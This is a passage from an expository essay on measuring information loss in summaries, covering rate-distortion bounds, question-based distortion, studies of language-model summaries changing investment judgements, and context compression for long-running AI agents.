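The method gives one point on the curve for each value of λ. Step 2 is the formula used earlier to work backwards from an agency's summaries to its implied costs. Each step minimises the rate plus λ times the distortion while holding fixed the quantity the other step updates, so the total never rises. The problem is convex, so the method can't get stuck at a false minimum.

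*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) applies the method to summaries of text and includes an example small enough to check by hand. A source produces one of four texts with equal probability, and there are four possible summaries. The table gives the penalty for each pairing of text and summary.

| Summary | Text 0000 | Text 0001 | Text 0011 | Text 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
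| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With λ = 1 and equal starting shares of 25 per cent, the first round changes the shares to 36, 27, 22 and 15 per cent. They settle at about 48, 25, 26 and 1 per cent. The summary 111 almost drops out because it suits only one text, and 00 is nearly as good for that text. At this point on the curve, the average penalty is 0.78 and the summary supplies 0.45 bits of information per text, or 0.11 per digit.

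Arda and Yener construct three summarisers for this source. The first may use only one digit, and does best by sending 0 for the text 0000 and 1 for everything else. The second may use up to two digits and sends 00 for the last two texts. The third may use up to three digits and always picks the summary with no penalty. The right-hand column below comes from running the algorithm on their example.

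| Average penalty | Longest summary, per digit of text | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The gap between the last two columns doesn't show how much a better summariser could save. The bound is 0.50 because two binary digits are enough to number four texts. But under the penalty table, only 111 is a perfect summary of 0111, so a summariser that must avoid every penalty needs three digits for that text. Shannon's theory allows any code the reader can decode, whereas a summary has to be readable as it stands, which can make it longer than the bound.

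### A limit for summaries of news articles

Arda and Yener's general definition is

R_S(D) = min I(S;T | ℓ(T)) / L,

where T is the text, S the summary, ℓ(T) the text's length and L the average length of a text. The minimum is over all ways of summarising that keep the average distortion at or below D. They measure information in letters of the alphabet in use, so R_S(D) is the number of letters of summary needed per letter of text. The proof that no summariser can do better follows Shannon's.

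The exact theorem applies to summaries whose length depends only on the length of the text. If texts of the same length can have summaries of different lengths, the reader also learns something from a summary's length, and the bound falls by up to one letter per text. This reduction matters for four-digit texts. In the example, the penalty-free summariser averages 0.44 digits of summary per digit of text, which is below the bound of 0.50. For an 800-word article the reduction is negligible.

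Applying the definition to real text is much harder, because nobody knows the probability of every possible article. Arda and Yener used a standard collection of about 300,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and word pieces. A string of only ten of these can take 10^50 forms, so the collection is far too small to show how likely each one is. (They note that the method Nagle and colleagues used for prompts, described in the previous section, is practical only when the compressor works by deleting words.)

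They replaced each article with an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. They assumed the embeddings follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and measured distortion as the squared distance between the embeddings of the text and its summary.

Under that assumption, the best scheme sets a common error level c and uses ½ · log2(v/c) bits for each direction in which the embeddings' variance v is greater than c, and no bits for the rest. If three directions have variances of 16, 4 and 1, and c is 1, they get two bits, one bit and none. Lowering c makes the summary more accurate but longer.

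To test the curve, Arda and Yener ran three widely used summarisers at various lengths on the collection's 11,490 test articles. All three produced more distortion than the curve requires at those lengths. Two had been trained on the same news collection and performed about equally well, while the third, trained on a different collection, did worse. The researchers take this ranking as confirmation that the distance between embeddings is a reliable measure. This is weak evidence, since many measures of resemblance would probably favour a summariser trained on the same kind of text.

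The curve is a true lower bound for the Gaussian model, but only an estimate for news articles. It must be wrong near zero distortion, where it rises to infinity, because copying the article gives zero distortion at a rate of one. The curve also depends on technical choices, such as how the embeddings are computed. When the researchers averaged the model's output over all the words in a text, the embeddings varied much less and the curve came out lower, so they used a different method.

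For plan review, the measure is the bigger problem. An embedding represents a whole document, so deleting one sentence about one eviction from a long report would probably move it very little. The squared distance gives that sentence no extra weight. A summary could therefore be close to this limit and still omit the effect that would have changed the official's mind.

### Counting the questions a summary leaves open

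A measure based on questions is easier for an official to inspect. Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, propose defining distortion as the share of questions answerable from a document that cannot be answered from its summary.

In their procedure, a language model first breaks the document into a tree of one-sentence statements, with the main point at the top and details below. The model turns each statement into questions with answers. It then compares the questions in pairs and splits any that overlap, so that no piece of information counts twice. For instance, if one statement is that someone ate a roll while out walking and another is that the same person ate it out of hunger, they become one question about eating the roll, one about the walk and one about the hunger. The rate is the summary's length,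 for example in words.

One can draw a curve for any summariser by making summaries of different lengths and counting the questions left unanswered at each length. Claypoole and colleagues call this an operational curve and give an example comparing two methods. The curve shows what a given method achieves, but nobody has shown how far it is from the theoretical minimum. If one method leaves fewer questions unanswered than another at the same length, the other's extra loss was avoidable.

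All questions count equally, however. If a report on the benefit change answers 500 questions, one for each kind of effect, a summary that omits only the answer about evictions has a distortion of 0.2 per cent. The official could give some questions more weight, but would then have to choose the weights, as with any other distortion measure. The questions also come from the document, so an effect the document never mentions can't lower the score.

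### Summaries that changed the decision

The most direct test of a summary is whether its readers make different decisions from readers of the original. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using documents from the large American companies in the S&P 100. They took 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. Language models reduced each document to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4 per cent of the original length.

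Two other language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as investors. Each read either the original or the summary and gave probabilities that the outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish. The researchers averaged three readings and counted a flip whenever the most likely label differed between the original and the summary. Because language models don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers also measured how often the label changed when a model read the original again.

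| What the model read | Flips, filings | Flips, investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary from an ordinary prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary from a prompt that asked for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Best of two summaries, checked against the original | 19.5% | 19.9% |

To find out what had gone missing, Lee and colleagues split the documents into single facts and labelled each one as a headline result, context or boilerplate. Context meant the caveats, comparisons and offsetting signals that a reader needs to interpret a headline. Context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent in the ordinary summaries. In the benefit example, the headline might be that 10,000 households lose money, and the context might be that this assumes the payment system works.

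When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had caused a flip, the original decision was restored in 37 per cent of the filings, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. The repaired summaries exceeded the length limit, so this test helps to explain the flips but does not offer a way to prevent them. The prompt that asked for context cut flips on filings by about ten percentage points with practically no change in summary length, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. On investor calls, where ordinary summaries had kept most of the context, the improvement was small enough to be chance.

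For the last row of the table, an AI agent gets summaries from two models, checks the original on the points where they disagree, and chooses the better-supported one. This procedure clearly beat the ordinary prompt, but its lead over the prompt that asked for context was within the margin of error.

Even with the best method, flips on filings remained well above the 7 per cent floor. For this one decision, lack of space explains none of the excess, because under decision-based measures a choice among three labels needs at most 1.58 bits, and even a few bullet points take thousands of bits. A summary that gave only the reader's own verdict on the full document would cause no more flips than rereading. Some of the excess might become unavoidable if the same bullet points also had to serve readers with other questions, but the study didn't test that.

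More space alone didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers raised the limit from 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 documents, the probabilities moved closer to those for the original, but flips stayed well above the floor. The decisions also depended on the summariser, and any two of the four compared led to the same label only about 75 per cent of the time.

A flip is a cruder measure than decision regret, because a change from bullish to neutral counts as much as one from bullish to bearish, and the label based on the original may itself be wrong. In a separate test with a commercial forecasting product, predictions of share returns had an 8.3 per cent higher correlation with actual returns when they were based on summaries made by the checking procedure than when they were based on the original documents. Predictions based on ordinary summaries were worse than those based on the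 originals.

### Agents that act on summaries of their own history

Long tasks done by AI agents are a harsher test of summaries, because a bad summary can make the task fail. When an agent's history becomes too long, a language model replaces the older part with a summary and the agent continues from there. This can happen many times in one task.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how summaries affect an agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications. An agent there can recover almost any fact a summary omits by querying the application again. The researchers restored the applications to the same state at 590 points where a summary had replaced part of the history, then let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the summary or the text it had replaced. With the summary, the agent made on average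 about 0.11 more actions that the application rejected at the first step. From the second step on, it also repeated more of its earlier queries.

Little information was lost in Kolmogorov's sense, since the applications still held the facts. But the agent lost stored work, because it had to find out again what it had done and where it stood. This loss matters if computing time sets the limit, and counting missing facts would not detect it. The researchers say their experiments can't fully distinguish information the summary omitted from information it kept but the agent failed to use.

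In one comparison, agents that kept only their latest steps, word for word, did as well as agents that summarised their history, or slightly better, at every length limit except the tightest. At that limit, agents with summaries completed 72.8 per cent of tasks and agents with only the latest steps completed 42.2 per cent.

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, examines the harm done by individual summaries. At each of 197 points, the researchers continued the task nine times with the summary and nine times without it. The agent needed more steps after 151 of the summaries, but only 12 added more than five steps. Only 11 summaries reduced the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, for example from 90 per cent to below 40. Harmful summaries also occurred in successful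 runs, where the agent had recovered. Task success is therefore a poor guide to whether the summaries were sound, and the average effect of a summary is of little use in estimating how harmful the worst one is.

The group then used the harmful cases to rewrite the summariser's instructions, leaving the agent and the length limit unchanged. The table shows the average share of tasks the agent completed over three runs, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and summariser.

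| Set of tasks | Full history | Standard instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 84.1% | 78.6% | 84.7% |
| OfficeBench (office software) | 82.1% | 76.5% | 81.1% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 85.8% | 74.2% | 80.8% |

On the first two sets, better instructions removed nearly all the measured loss. The longest input the agent had to read was about the same length with either version of the instructions, so extra space doesn't explain the improvement. On the customer service tasks, a gap of five points remained. It isn't clear from the experiment whether still better instructions could remove this gap or whether it is unavoidable at that length. Results on these tasks also varied by about eight points between runs, so the gap itself is uncertain.

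Microsoft researchers tried to keep only the parts of the history on which later actions depend. Dixit, Bastos and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, express the aim as an information bottleneck, a relative of Shannon's rate-distortion problem:

minimise I(H;Z) − β · I(Z;Y).

Here H is the history, Z is the part the agent keeps, Y is what the agent will do next, and β sets how much the future matters compared with brevity. The information lost about Y serves as the distortion. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real agent, so FOCUS has a language model sketch several plans for the rest of the task and list the earlier steps on which each plan relies. It keeps the steps that appear often in these lists. A second check keeps unlisted steps whose loss could lead the agent to repeat a mistake, such as trying a password that already failed.

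Dixit and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that deleting a set of steps from an agent's history changes the agent's likely behaviour by at most the chance that a plan relies on one of those steps, multiplied by the largest change that such a deletion could cause. This bounds the harm from a given deletion, but it doesn't determine how short a history could be.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent, FOCUS completed 64.9 per cent of the AppWorld tasks, compared with 56.0 per cent for the agent with its full history. Without the check for past mistakes, FOCUS completed 56.5 per cent. By the data processing inequality, the shorter history can't have contained more information than the full one, so the agent must have made better use of it. The advantage may be smaller for stronger models. In the Virginia and Nokia experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, the best summaries did about as well as the full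 history on the same tasks.

The measured loss from a summary is thus the harm from missing information minus the benefit of having less to read. If the benefit is large enough, a summary can score as well as the full record even if it omits something important. An official comparing a one-page summary with a million-line annex would have the same problem, since few people could use the annex well.

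### Tests with people

None of these experiments had human readers, and Lee and colleagues leave comparison with human judgement to future work. They cite research by Alessa and others, who found that text from language models can shift people's purchase decisions. Participants in the user study mentioned at the start also overlooked small errors. Both findings suggest that people are not immune, but neither shows how often an official would decide differently after reading a summary.

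An experiment could copy the financial study. Some officials would judge a plan from the full record and others from summaries of equal length by different writers. A third group would judge the full record twice, so that the researchers don't blame the summaries for ordinary inconsistency. But officials can read the full record only if it is short. For a million-line record, the researchers would need a substitute, such as the verdict of a team of analysts who had spent weeks with the data, and those analysts would also be working from summaries they had made for themselves.
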